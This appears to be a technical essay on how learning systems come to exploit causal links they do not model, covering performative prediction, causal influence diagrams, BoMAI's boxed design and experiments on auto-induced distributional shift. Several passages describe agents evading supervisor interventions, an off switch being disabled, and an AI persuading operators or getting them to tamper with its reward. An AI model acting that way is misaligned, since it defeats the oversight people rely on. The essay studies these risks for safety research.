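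Derivatives give little guidance in such a task. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that the policy gradient can be exponentially small in the number of steps, as can many of its higher derivatives. A method that stops where the gradient is tiny would therefore stop at a poor starting policy. In practice, the estimated gradient is usually exactly zero, because none of the sampled episodes reaches the reward.

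Random drift in the weights is a poor substitute for a gradient. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) models training on a flat stretch as a random walk and points out that such a walk may never reach its target in three or more dimensions. An idealised walk in d dimensions that starts at distance R from a point has a probability of (r/R)^(d−2) of ever coming within distance r of it. If r is half of R, that is about one in a thousand in 12 dimensions, and neural networks have millions of weights, each of which adds a dimension.

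Partial rewards greatly reduce the number of tries needed. If the score rises a little after each correct choice, and training secures each choice before the next, each step takes about four tries. Six steps then take about 24 tries, and twenty steps take about 80 instead of a trillion. Thompson's tone circuit developed this way, through thousands of generations of small improvements.

Partial rewards can also lead learning away from an exploit. *PC-PG* (2020) tested learners on a lock in which every correct step brought a small penalty, a wrong step led to a dead end without penalty, and only the far end gave a large reward. PPO, a widely used relative of REINFORCE, solved the two-step version but failed on longer ones because it learned to head for the dead end. The paper's own algorithm, which seeks out unfamiliar states, solved every length tested. One learning algorithm may therefore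 find an exploit that is penalised at first, while another does not.

Prior knowledge also shortens the search. If a policy already makes each correct choice with probability 0.9, it completes a 20-step sequence about 12% of the time. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies this dependence in language models given reinforcement learning after earlier training. Its theorem on the "necessity of coverage" uses tasks with a single rewarded response, where much depends on the probability the starting model assigns to that response. A pretrained policy may have learned the right habits from human examples without representing the causal link through which they lead to reward. A long exploit by such a policy is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it looks.

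An agent that plans can avoid the search if its internal model includes the causal link, because it can test sequences of actions inside the model and carry out the right one on the first attempt. If a policy with no relevant experience carried out a long exploit that offered no partial rewards, that would be good evidence that something inside the policy represents the link.

### Learning and planning with a model

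Relying on a model can also make a learner miss a link that REINFORCE would find. Williams contrasts REINFORCE with backpropagation. REINFORCE correlates variations in behaviour with variations in reward, while backpropagation uses known effects of each part of a system on the next. Some agents backpropagate through a learned model of the environment, which predicts how an action changes the state and how the state determines the score. The chain rule then gives the effect of the action on the predicted score. This can be much more efficient than trial and error, but it credits only the effects that the model contains.

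Suppose the timer program's model has no clock and calculates the score as ten divided by the true running time. The model predicts a score of 1.0 for both methods, so the gradient between them is zero, and it stays zero even if the program runs B a million times and scores 1.2 every time.

The result depends on where the model's predicted scores come from. Here the designers wrote the scoring formula. If they had fitted it to recorded scores instead, the model's predictions would reflect the link without the model representing the clock, as in the planning version of the program described earlier.

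Absorbing the link requires suitable data. If the recorded runs used A for every short list and B for every long one, the data would not show whether the method or the length raised the score. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang) analyses the same difficulty for predictions that influence people. When a deployed system's predictions are a fixed function of a person's features, data from that system cannot in general separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Adding randomness to the predictions makes the separation possible, and other conditions can too, such as predictions that take only a few distinct values. In the paper's experiments, ordinary supervised learning recovered the effect under these conditions, provided that the data included the predictions.

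Planners can also make the opposite mistake and exploit links that exist only in their models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a pair of transition models as exploitable if two policies rank in opposite orders under them. A planner that uses one model may then prefer a policy that is worse in the environment the other describes.

The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the available policies include a continuous range of probabilities. At any policy, each model implies a direction in which small changes raise the expected reward. If the two directions ever differ, some small change raises the expected reward under one model and lowers it under the other, which creates a reversal. If they never differ, the models rank all policies identically. The result holds even among policies that are close to optimal.

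It exempts models that value every policy equally, such as the clockless timer model, which predicts 1.0 for any mixture of A and B. A planner using that model would be indifferent between the methods and would neither seek out the exploit nor avoid it, so leaving a link out of a model doesn't guarantee that the agent won't exploit it.

Small reversals may be harmless, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before large ones become possible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, δ is the model's largest error in transition probabilities, and ε is the largest reversal in total reward that the designers will tolerate. The safe planning horizon is

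H = ½ · [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

With ε = 1, an error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% allows 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold. These are worst-case figures for environments with finitely many states and actions, and they don't establish that a given planner will find the bad policy.

Still, these exploits differ from those in the last section. A planner that exploits an error in its own model usually loses real reward and, according to the paper, lacks the trial and error that would correct a model-free learner. Exploiting a simulator bug raises the measured score, so trial and error reinforces the behaviour. When designers train a policy entirely inside a learned model, as they have for some recent systems, the model serves as the simulator. Selection can then favour behaviour that exploits the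 model's errors, just as it favoured behaviour that exploited integration errors to propel Karl Sims's swimming creatures.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Supervised learning trains a system to match recorded answers. If the answers are fixed before training starts, predictions can't change them, so the system gets no credit for influencing the world. But predictions often affect the events they are about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges the customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

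Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people use a predictor with parameters θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the predictor's loss, or error, on a data point z. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk PR(θ) as the average loss on the data that the predictor itself brings about. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) writes out its gradient, where p_θ(z) is the probability of z under D(θ):

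∇PR(θ) = E[ ∇ℓ(z; θ) ] + E[ ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ log p_θ(z) ]

The first term lowers the loss by fitting the data better, and the second lowers it by changing the data. The second term has the same form as the policy gradient, but a training program can calculate ∇ log π_θ because it has the policy, whereas it can't calculate ∇ log p_θ without knowing how people will react. Ordinary supervised training uses only the first term. Engineers who want the second have to estimate it, and *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) proposes performative gradient descent to do this.

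Leaving out the second term does not prevent a predictor from influencing the world. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin has a feature x, which is either 1 or −1. The system predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, so predicting a higher chance of heads makes heads more likely, and ε sets the strength of this effect. If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, coins with x = 1 come up heads 60% of the time when the system predicts 50%.

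Now suppose engineers repeatedly retrain the system on the latest outcomes. It predicts 60%, which raises the true rate to 62.5%, then predicts 62.5%, and so on. Its predictions converge on 63.3%, which matches the true rate once people have reacted to that prediction. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, since retraining on the resulting data would leave the predictor unchanged. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and the data do not change too much when the predictor changes. Without those conditions, retraining may never converge.

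The stable prediction does not have the lowest possible loss. A predictor that takes its own influence into account would predict 70%, although heads then comes up only 65% of the time. The exaggeration adds some error, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, so the average squared error falls from 0.2322 to 0.2300. Perdomo and colleagues call this second prediction performatively optimal. In general, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), so the gap widens as predictions become more influential.

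Selection can reach the optimal point without anyone estimating the second term. Suppose engineers give versions of the predictor with different values of θ to separate groups of users and keep the version with the smallest error. Each version's error depends partly on how it influences its own users, so selection favours the one that predicts 70%. If the engineers instead deployed one version and tested the others against the same recorded outcomes, every candidate would be scored on outcomes shaped by the deployed version, and selection would favour accuracy alone. Whether selection favours influence therefore depends on how the candidates are tested, even when the predictor and loss function are the same.

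### Does a self-fulfilling prophecy require self-knowledge?

In 2019, AI safety researchers debated a more powerful version of this problem. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* imagines a general-purpose predictor, trained by something like gradient descent, whose users act on its answers. The worry is that it will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor probably would not choose self-fulfilling answers by default. Its model of the world might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat this object like any other. It would need special code to identify the object with itself. Without that code, it could not work out which of its possible answers would come true because it gave them. The post offered a prize for arguments about what could still go wrong.

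Evan Hubinger disagreed in the comments, arguing that training favours simple networks and that a predictor that needs a model of itself would be simpler if it reused its own machinery than if it stored a second copy. John_Maxwell replied that a system doesn't automatically learn how it works, any more than people are born knowing neuroscience. Hubinger's argument seems plausible when the network has to model itself in detail to fit the training data, but he accepted that otherwise it might have no self-model. This dispute is about whether a predictor could plan a self-fulfilling prophecy, but a predictor could also arrive at one without planning it.

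Lukas Finnveden raised the other possibility. If a network happened to make predictions that made themselves come true, training would favour them whether or not the network had a concept of itself, provided that the predictions affected the data used to score it. John_Maxwell answered that the training examples in standard machine learning are fixed, so a network's predictions cannot affect them.

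Both are right, but about different training procedures. In the coin example, training on fixed data doesn't reward influence. When engineers retrain on the latest outcomes, the system drifts to a self-consistent prediction, and when they select among separately deployed versions, it moves past that point. The coin predictor is a single adjustable number, so it has no self-knowledge in any of these cases. Finnveden's account needs one correction, because selection for low loss doesn't always favour predictions that come true exactly. The coin predictor with the lowest loss overstates the chance of heads by five percentage points.

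Demski described another route, which works through the user. Suppose someone often does whatever the predictor forecasts. The person's behaviour becomes a little more regular, the predictor learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. The result is a self-fulfilling prophecy, even though neither the person nor the predictor was searching for one. Demski added that a predictor that anticipated this process could jump to its end point. That would require a model of how people respond to predictions, whereas the gradual version requires only repeated training.

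In a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that a predictor's lack of self-awareness is not a sufficient safeguard against such prophecies. Two predictors that have no information about themselves but receive each other's forecasts could move step by step towards a self-fulfilling answer. A predictor could also reach one if it treats another forecaster as always right, since it might revise its account of the future until that forecaster's prediction and the outcome agreed. When a reader asked for details, Maxwell worked through this second case and conceded that it would not necessarily happen.

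Maxwell proposed asking what would happen if everyone ignored the prediction. This is not enough if training still uses outcomes that the predictions influenced, because those outcomes show what happened when people did not ignore them. Engineers could instead withhold a random sample of predictions and train only on the events that followed the withheld ones. A withheld prediction cannot affect its own outcome through its readers, so training no longer rewards that kind of influence, whether or not the predictor has a model of itself. The drawback is that the system learns only from predictions that nobody used.

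## What causal influence diagrams say about incentives and knowledge

Withholding some predictions from users works because it cuts a causal path that runs from a prediction, through its readers, to the outcome used in training. Engineers have to find such a path before they can cut it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding one. The method represents a decision problem as a graph, called a causal influence diagram, and defines which variables an agent could gain from influencing. It requires no information about the inside of the agent, which makes it easy to apply but limits what it can establish about the agent's knowledge.

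### The timer example as a diagram

A causal influence diagram has decision nodes, utility nodes for the score, and structure nodes for everything else. Most arrows mean that one variable directly affects another, but an arrow into a decision means that the agent observes the variable before it chooses. Arrows into decisions have the same meaning in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which uses the diagrams to study how people might get an AI system to report what it knows. A diagram shows which variables the agent observes, but it cannot show whether the agent knows about the effects that the other arrows represent.

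The diagram for the timer program has three chains:

lists → method → clock speed → score

method → running time → score

method → room temperature

The program observes only the lists, so no arrow runs from the clock to the method.

A structural causal influence model adds a formula for every node except the decision, along with random inputs. The agent's policy supplies the missing formula. In the timer example, let R be the true running time in seconds, K the speed of the clock relative to an accurate one, and U the score. R is 10 for both methods, K is 1 under method A and 5/6 under method B, and U = 10/(R · K). Method A therefore scores 1.0 and method B scores 1.2, so every optimal policy always uses B.

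### Control and response

A variable has positive value of control if the agent's best achievable average score would rise once it could decide how that variable behaves. If the clock can run at a tenth of its normal speed, a program that could set the clock would score 10, so the clock has positive value of control. This definition ignores whether the agent can actually exert that control. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that it would give a chess program an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could bring that about.

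An instrumental control incentive covers only influence that the agent's decision really has. Defining it requires separating the decision's effect through one variable from its other effects. Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Doing so affects test results both directly and through attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, we can suppose that the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been if the lecture had gone online. This is a nested counterfactual, because the hypothetical test results depend on hypothetical attendance.

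In symbols, X_d is the value that variable X would take if the agent made decision d, and U_{X_d} is the utility if X took that value while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. An instrumental control incentive on X exists if, for every optimal policy π\*, some decision d gives

E_π\*[ U_{X_d} | o ] ≠ E_π\*[ U | o ]

where o is what the agent observes.

The timer program's optimal decision is B, which scores 1.2. If the program still used B but the clock ran as it would under A, the score would be 10/(10 · 1) = 1.0. Because the scores differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on the clock, although the program never observes the clock. There is no such incentive on the running time, because both methods take ten seconds and the score stays at 1.2. There is none on the room temperature either, because it doesn't affect the score.

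Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The path is necessary because X_d is just X if the decision cannot affect X, and changing X makes no difference to the utility if X cannot affect it. Conversely, they show that for any diagram with such a path, one can choose formulas that create the incentive, so the path establishes only that an incentive is possible. Running time lies on such a path, but with the numbers in this example there is no such incentive on it.

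Because the criterion needs no numbers, designers can use it before they know how strong each effect is. *MONA* (2025), for instance, applies it to a myopic training method in which each action gets credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action has a control incentive on every later state and reward, but under the myopic method it has one only on the next state and that step's two rewards.

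A response incentive concerns influence in the other direction, from the world to the decision. A variable has one if every optimal policy would change its decision in response to some change in that variable. The timer program receives no information about the clock, so the clock has no response incentive. Suppose engineers sometimes reverse the wiring so that B speeds up the clock and scores below 1.0, and a light that the program can detect comes on when they do. Every optimal policy then uses A when the light is on and B when it is off, so the wiring has a response incentive. But a program could follow such a policy with a rule about the light alone. Neither kind of incentive requires the agent to represent the clock.

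### From incentives to behaviour

These definitions refer to optimal policies in the true environment and don't mention beliefs. They establish what optimisation would favour, which may differ from what a particular learner finds. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour, one that assumes an agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A learner that improves by trial and error often doesn't meet that assumption. If an exploit takes twenty steps and gives a reward only at the end, the diagram contains the incentive from the start of training, even though blind trial and error will almost never find the exploit.

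An instrumental control incentive does not even imply that the best policy uses the influence. Suppose a third method, C, really finishes in five seconds and leaves the clock alone. It scores 2.0, so every optimal policy uses it and the clock stays accurate. The program can't use C and also slow the clock as B does, but if it could, it would score 10/(5 · 5/6) = 2.4. The clock still has an instrumental control incentive because the program could change its score if it could influence the clock separately from its choice of method.

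The opposite mistake is to treat a variable without an incentive as safe. If method B warms the room more than A does, every optimal policy warms the room. Everitt and colleagues count this as a side effect because the temperature has no path to the score. Heat can damage nearby equipment whether or not anything rewards it. But the missing incentive does rule out optimisation pressure towards a warmer room for its own sake.

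The most serious practical limitation is that someone has to draw the right arrows. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowledge of the causal relationships, and say these often follow from the designers' choices. That is true of the intended parts of a system, but an outside dependency is a link the designers left out. Engineers who didn't know about the shared power supply would draw a path from method to running time to score, apply the criterion correctly and find no incentive on the clock. Layzell's plans for the NOT gate would not have shown current returning through the oscilloscope. A diagram with no dangerous paths is therefore reassuring only to the extent that someone has searched thoroughly for missing arrows.

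### Diagrams of what an algorithm optimises

Some learning algorithms optimise something other than the true score, so a correct diagram of the environment can still mislead. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) therefore draw the causal structure that an algorithm in effect optimises, which can differ from the structure that generated its data.

Someone else may alter an agent's actions, as when a supervisor stops a robot from entering a dangerous area. A causal diagram of the true environment then has an arrow from the supervisor's rule to the action the robot carries out. The robot could get more reward by avoiding places where the supervisor intervenes, or by adjusting its policy so that it doesn't trigger an intervention.

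Evolution strategies score whole policies by their total reward, so interventions affect the result and the arrow belongs in the diagram. Q-learning, a common model-free method, instead learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The values it settles on satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The formula assumes that the agent will carry out the best next action exactly as chosen. The supervisor's rule appears nowhere in it. Langlois and Everitt prove that, provided training tries every action in every state infinitely often, Q-learning converges on the values for an environment with no supervisor. The arrow from the supervisor's rule therefore drops out of its diagram, along with any incentive to evade intervention.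 Their experiments agree: evolution strategies learned to disable an off switch, and Q-learning did not.

The two algorithms have the same information about the supervisor, and neither needs to observe the rule. Langlois and Everitt note that an algorithm trained only on samples of experience still produces a different policy for each rule if the rule affects its updates. They suggest that designers could use an algorithm's built-in assumptions to "intentionally blind agents" to parts of their environment. This is a better safeguard than ignorance because it stops training from giving credit for the effect and also stops the agent from planning it.

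This blindness is also a narrow safeguard. Q-learning would easily find the timer exploit, because the extra 0.2 points from method B are part of the immediate reward R. The blindness also has a drawback, since Q-learning will not learn to avoid damage that changes how the robot carries out its actions.

### Beliefs and intentions

Researchers can include an agent's beliefs in the analysis by drawing the diagram as the agent understands the world. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these subjective diagrams from objective ones. Economists also use subjective causal graphs to model people. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) gives the example of someone who overrates cold calling because her causal model leaves out its effect on reputation. If she learned only from her total results, she might give up cold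 calling without adding reputation to her model.

Ward and colleagues use subjective diagrams to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

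When chance plays no part, the formal condition is

E_π[ U ] ≤ E_π̂[ U_{Y_π} ]

Here π is the agent's policy, π̂ is an alternative, and Y_π means that the outcomes Y take the values they would have had under π. No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the condition, which excludes side effects. For example, a timer program might plan with a full model of the clock. Its policy is to use B, which scores 1.2. If it used A but the clock ran as slowly as it does under B, it would also score 1.2. The condition holds, so this program intends to slow the clock.

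A planner whose model contains only the recorded scores has a simpler subjective diagram, method → score. It intends to get the high score but not to slow the clock, because its model contains no clock. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only outcomes it believes it can affect. They draw a comparison with a case from philosophy in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis causes the death he wanted, but he does not intend to cause it by running over the pedestrian.

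The graphical criterion for intention is the same as for an instrumental control incentive, a path from the decision through the outcome to utility, except that the path must exist in the agent's own model. The claim that ignorance makes an agent safe is therefore true of intention, because an agent cannot intend to exploit a link it doesn't represent. The evolved timer programs have no model, so they don't intend anything about the clock, but they slow it as reliably as the planner that intends to.

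Reading a subjective diagram off a neural network is difficult, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In other researchers' experiments, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level still ran there when they placed the coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many positions did change course.

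The test can mislead when the guarantee also changes something else. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, or that the new wording may have led it to give harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness.

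The behavioural and subjective definitions of intention provably agree if the agent responds optimally to every possible intervention and departs from its default policy only when it gains by doing so. This condition is demanding and comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal model, as later theorems make precise. For systems that fall well short of it, a change in behaviour is weaker evidence of intention.

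### Adaptation by the training process

The result of the behavioural test depends on whether the observer allows retraining. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this choice explicit. It defines an agent as a system that would switch to a different policy if the effects of its actions changed.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse that chooses to go left or right on ice. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it 70% of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped the wrong way 75% of the time, going right would succeed only 30% of the time. The mouse counts as an agent because it would go left if it were aware of the change. To represent this, they give each variable a second node, which stands for the rule governing that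 variable, and draw an arrow from the rule for slipping to the mouse's decision rule.

An installed thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the room's heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that a trained reinforcement learning policy with frozen weights generally isn't an agent, whereas the training process is.

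The timer program follows the same pattern. If engineers reverse the wiring, continued selection adapts to the change, but the finished program does not. This fits Kenton and colleagues' argument that simple agents often "derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them". The selection process does not represent the clock either, because it compares scores, and those comparisons encode nothing about clocks. Adaptation can therefore be evidence of goal-directed influence even when no part of the system represents the link.

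This approach also exposes errors in ordinary diagrams. Everitt and colleagues had discussed a system that is rewarded for clicks on the posts it recommends. Posts change users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. They proposed rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. In the new diagram, no path runs from the posts through the changed opinions to the reward.

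Kenton and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on how engineers build the user model. If the model is fitted to past data from people whose opinions had already shifted in response to posts, its predictions include the effect of those shifts. A change in how people respond to posts would then change the reward, and training would adapt the recommendations to it. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must not include such effects, but the diagram is the same whether or not it does. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criterion is reliable only when the rule governing each variable other than the decision is independent of the other rules. The timer program's designers would also have to check for this independence if they replaced the clock with a model fitted to its past readings.

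Splitting a system into parts can also hide an incentive. In an actor-critic system, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. The system as a whole learns to influence the environment to get reward. But if an analyst treats only the critic as an agent, one apparently reasonable diagram contains no incentive to influence the environment, because the critic's score depends only on the accuracy of its predictions. Kenton and colleagues attribute this objection to Christiano. Their method identifies two agents, so the single-agent criterion does not apply, but a coarser diagram of the whole system contains the expected incentive.

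### Boxed Myopic AI

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a design meant to remove any incentive to influence the outside world. Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI) runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of zero. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only.

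Suppose BoMAI persuades the operator to do something outside that would eventually give BoMAI control of its reward. By the time the operator leaves, the episode's rewards are already fixed. The true diagram contains a path from BoMAI's actions to the outside world, but no path from the outside world to the rewards BoMAI is trying to maximise, so by the graphical criterion it has no instrumental control incentive on the outside world.

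The criterion does allow an incentive to influence the operator, whose opinion lies on the path from text to reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI would aim for convincing answers, which would be correct only to the extent that operators can recognise correct answers. They also consider blackmail, but argue that BoMAI could hardly make a credible threat, because an operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

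BoMAI plans with a learned model, so the path must be absent from that model as well as from the true diagram. Cohen and colleagues describe a worrying alternative in which the model treats the reward as whatever number a memory cell eventually contains, so that someone could alter it after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits past experience exactly as well as the correct one. BoMAI would have an incentive to get the operator to tamper with the cell if it believed this model. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that "nice" properties of a causal influence diagram don't guarantee nice behaviour.

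Cohen and colleagues' solution is to favour models that need little memory during an episode. Each model's initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it may use between reading an action and producing the rewards, and β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells make a model about a thousand times less probable at the start. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to simulate those events during the episode, whereas the correct model can simulate them afterwards, when memory is unlimited. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually uses only models in which its current rewards do not depend on outside effects of its current actions.

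The result assumes that the room blocks all other routes by which information could escape, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers. This last requirement makes BoMAI far too demanding to run. The most questionable assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous kind of dependence needs more memory than the correct one. Cohen and colleagues support it by noting that, among programs that scored above the median on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This is weak support because those programs were not competing models of the same room.

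Cohen and colleagues intend the design to work even if BoMAI became omniscient, and they expect an advanced version to infer that the outside world exists without observing it. Accurate knowledge makes the design safe, since a BoMAI that correctly understood the room would see that schemes outside it could not increase its reward in time. The main danger is a mistaken belief about where its rewards come from.

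The theorem also covers only BoMAI's own planning. If developers ran many versions and kept the ones whose advice was most profitable outside, this selection would reward outside effects even though no single episode did.

The argument does depend on BoMAI's ignorance in the period before the guarantee applies. Cohen and colleagues expect that, well before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans, it will have learned that opening the door ends its rewards. They do not prove this, and they describe the argument as "hand-waving".

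## Experiments on which learning algorithms exploit outside effects

Selecting among many copies of BoMAI could undo the safety of its short credit window. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied a small version of this problem. They trained learners that got credit only for immediate results, added a second selection process, and checked whether the learners began to influence their own future data. Many did, although the performance measure had not changed.

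Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm causes. For example, if engineers judge a recommender system by how well it predicts clicks, it can score higher by making better predictions or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Such shifts are sometimes welcome, as when a collision alarm makes its own predictions false by helping drivers avoid crashes.

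### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it performs the behaviour. For example, a learner could score better by fitting its predictions to the test set, so the incentive to do this is present, but engineers hide it by keeping the test set out of training.

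An instrumental control incentive is a property of a decision problem. It is harder to establish whether a particular algorithm reveals that incentive to a learner, because a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive if it is unlucky or lacks capacity or training. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. Each environment offers an intended way to do well and a second way that works by changing future data. A learner fails if it uses the second way.

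If an incentive is hidden from an agent, the behaviour may still occur by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to prohibiting the behaviour. For example, a recommender should have no incentive to change people's preferences, but it also shouldn't try to stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

### The prediction test

In the first test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both have an average of zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ is s · σ², where s is a hidden state equal to 0 or 1. The next state is 0 if the learner's prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The loss is the squared error.

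The best immediate prediction is zero for both numbers. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ raises the expected squared error on y₂ from 1 to about 1.25, but it also makes y₁ exactly zero at the next step, which lowers the expected squared error on y₁ by σ². Predicting this way therefore reduces total error in the long run if σ² is more than 0.25.

Plain gradient descent does not learn to make this sacrifice. If ŷ₂ is the prediction for y₂, the average slope of the loss is 2ŷ₂, so updates tend to pull the prediction back to zero. The update does not account for the current prediction's effect on the next step's variance. Ordinary supervised training likewise leaves out the effect of a bank's forecasts on its customers' behaviour.

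Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, PBT ranks the learners, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Its usual purpose is to tune those settings, but it also copies the learned weights, so it selects for behaviour as well.

In this test, PBT ranked learners by their loss on the last step of the interval. A learner that predicts more than 0.5 for y₂ probably did so on the previous step too, so its y₁ tends to be easy to predict and it tends to rank higher. Plain training almost always passed the test, but PBT with a large population often failed.

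### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

The second test is a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and on its own choice in the previous round:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward in the current round by ½ but lowers the reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues wanted a myopic agent, so defecting counts as passing the test. Cooperation here stands for any sacrifice of current performance to change future conditions, such as showing users articles that will make them more predictable.

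The policy is a single number, which determines the probability p of defecting. The agent observes nothing, not even its own last choice. REINFORCE trains it by crediting each choice with the immediate reward only. Since the agent draws each choice separately, its current choice gives almost no information about its previous one, and defecting earns ½ more on average. The expected update is ½p(1 − p), which always favours defection.

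PBT instead compares whole learners by their reward on the last step of an interval. A learner that usually cooperates probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its reward is usually 0, while a learner that usually defects usually gets −½. PBT therefore tends to copy cooperators, even though the training inside each interval pushes every learner towards defection.

Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. PBT produced cooperation only if the population was large enough and the interval between rounds of copying was short enough. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners for PBT to copy. A short interval allows more copying for the same amount of ordinary training, which would otherwise undo the effect of the copying.

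PBT sometimes failed the test even when T was 1. This is surprising, because an outer loop that scores a single step covers no longer a period than the training inside it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT can optimise over a longer period and can also pick up the correlation between a learner's present policy and its previous action. The second mechanism doesn't need a long interval.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate it with five learners that all cooperate and get 0. If one switches to defection, it gets ½, and PBT replaces another learner with a copy of it. In the next round the original defector faces its own earlier defection and gets −½, while the new copy gets ½. They describe this as a repeating cycle, but under their rules both defectors get −½ in the round after that. The cooperators still get 0, so PBT begins to replace defectors with copies of cooperators, and defection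 soon dies out.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

In one of two control experiments that separated the mechanisms, Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE as the outer loop and trained it on the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, so assigning credit over more than one step can be enough to produce it.

The other experiment had no outer loop. A myopic Q-learning agent tracked the average reward for each action, usually took the action with the higher average, and chose at random 10% of the time. It should have learned to defect, but in three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues present in detail, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

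When such an agent has been cooperating and tries defection, it gets ½, which can raise defection's average above cooperation's. The agent then starts to defect regularly, but gets −½ from the second defection onwards, so defection's average falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. In the runs that kept cooperating, both averages stayed near −0.07. In the runs that settled on defection, the averages were about −0.45 for defection and −0.92 for cooperation.

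The agent stores only these averages and cannot observe its previous action, so it cannot represent that cooperating now brings a better reward later. It still earns more than it would if it had learned to defect as its designers intended.

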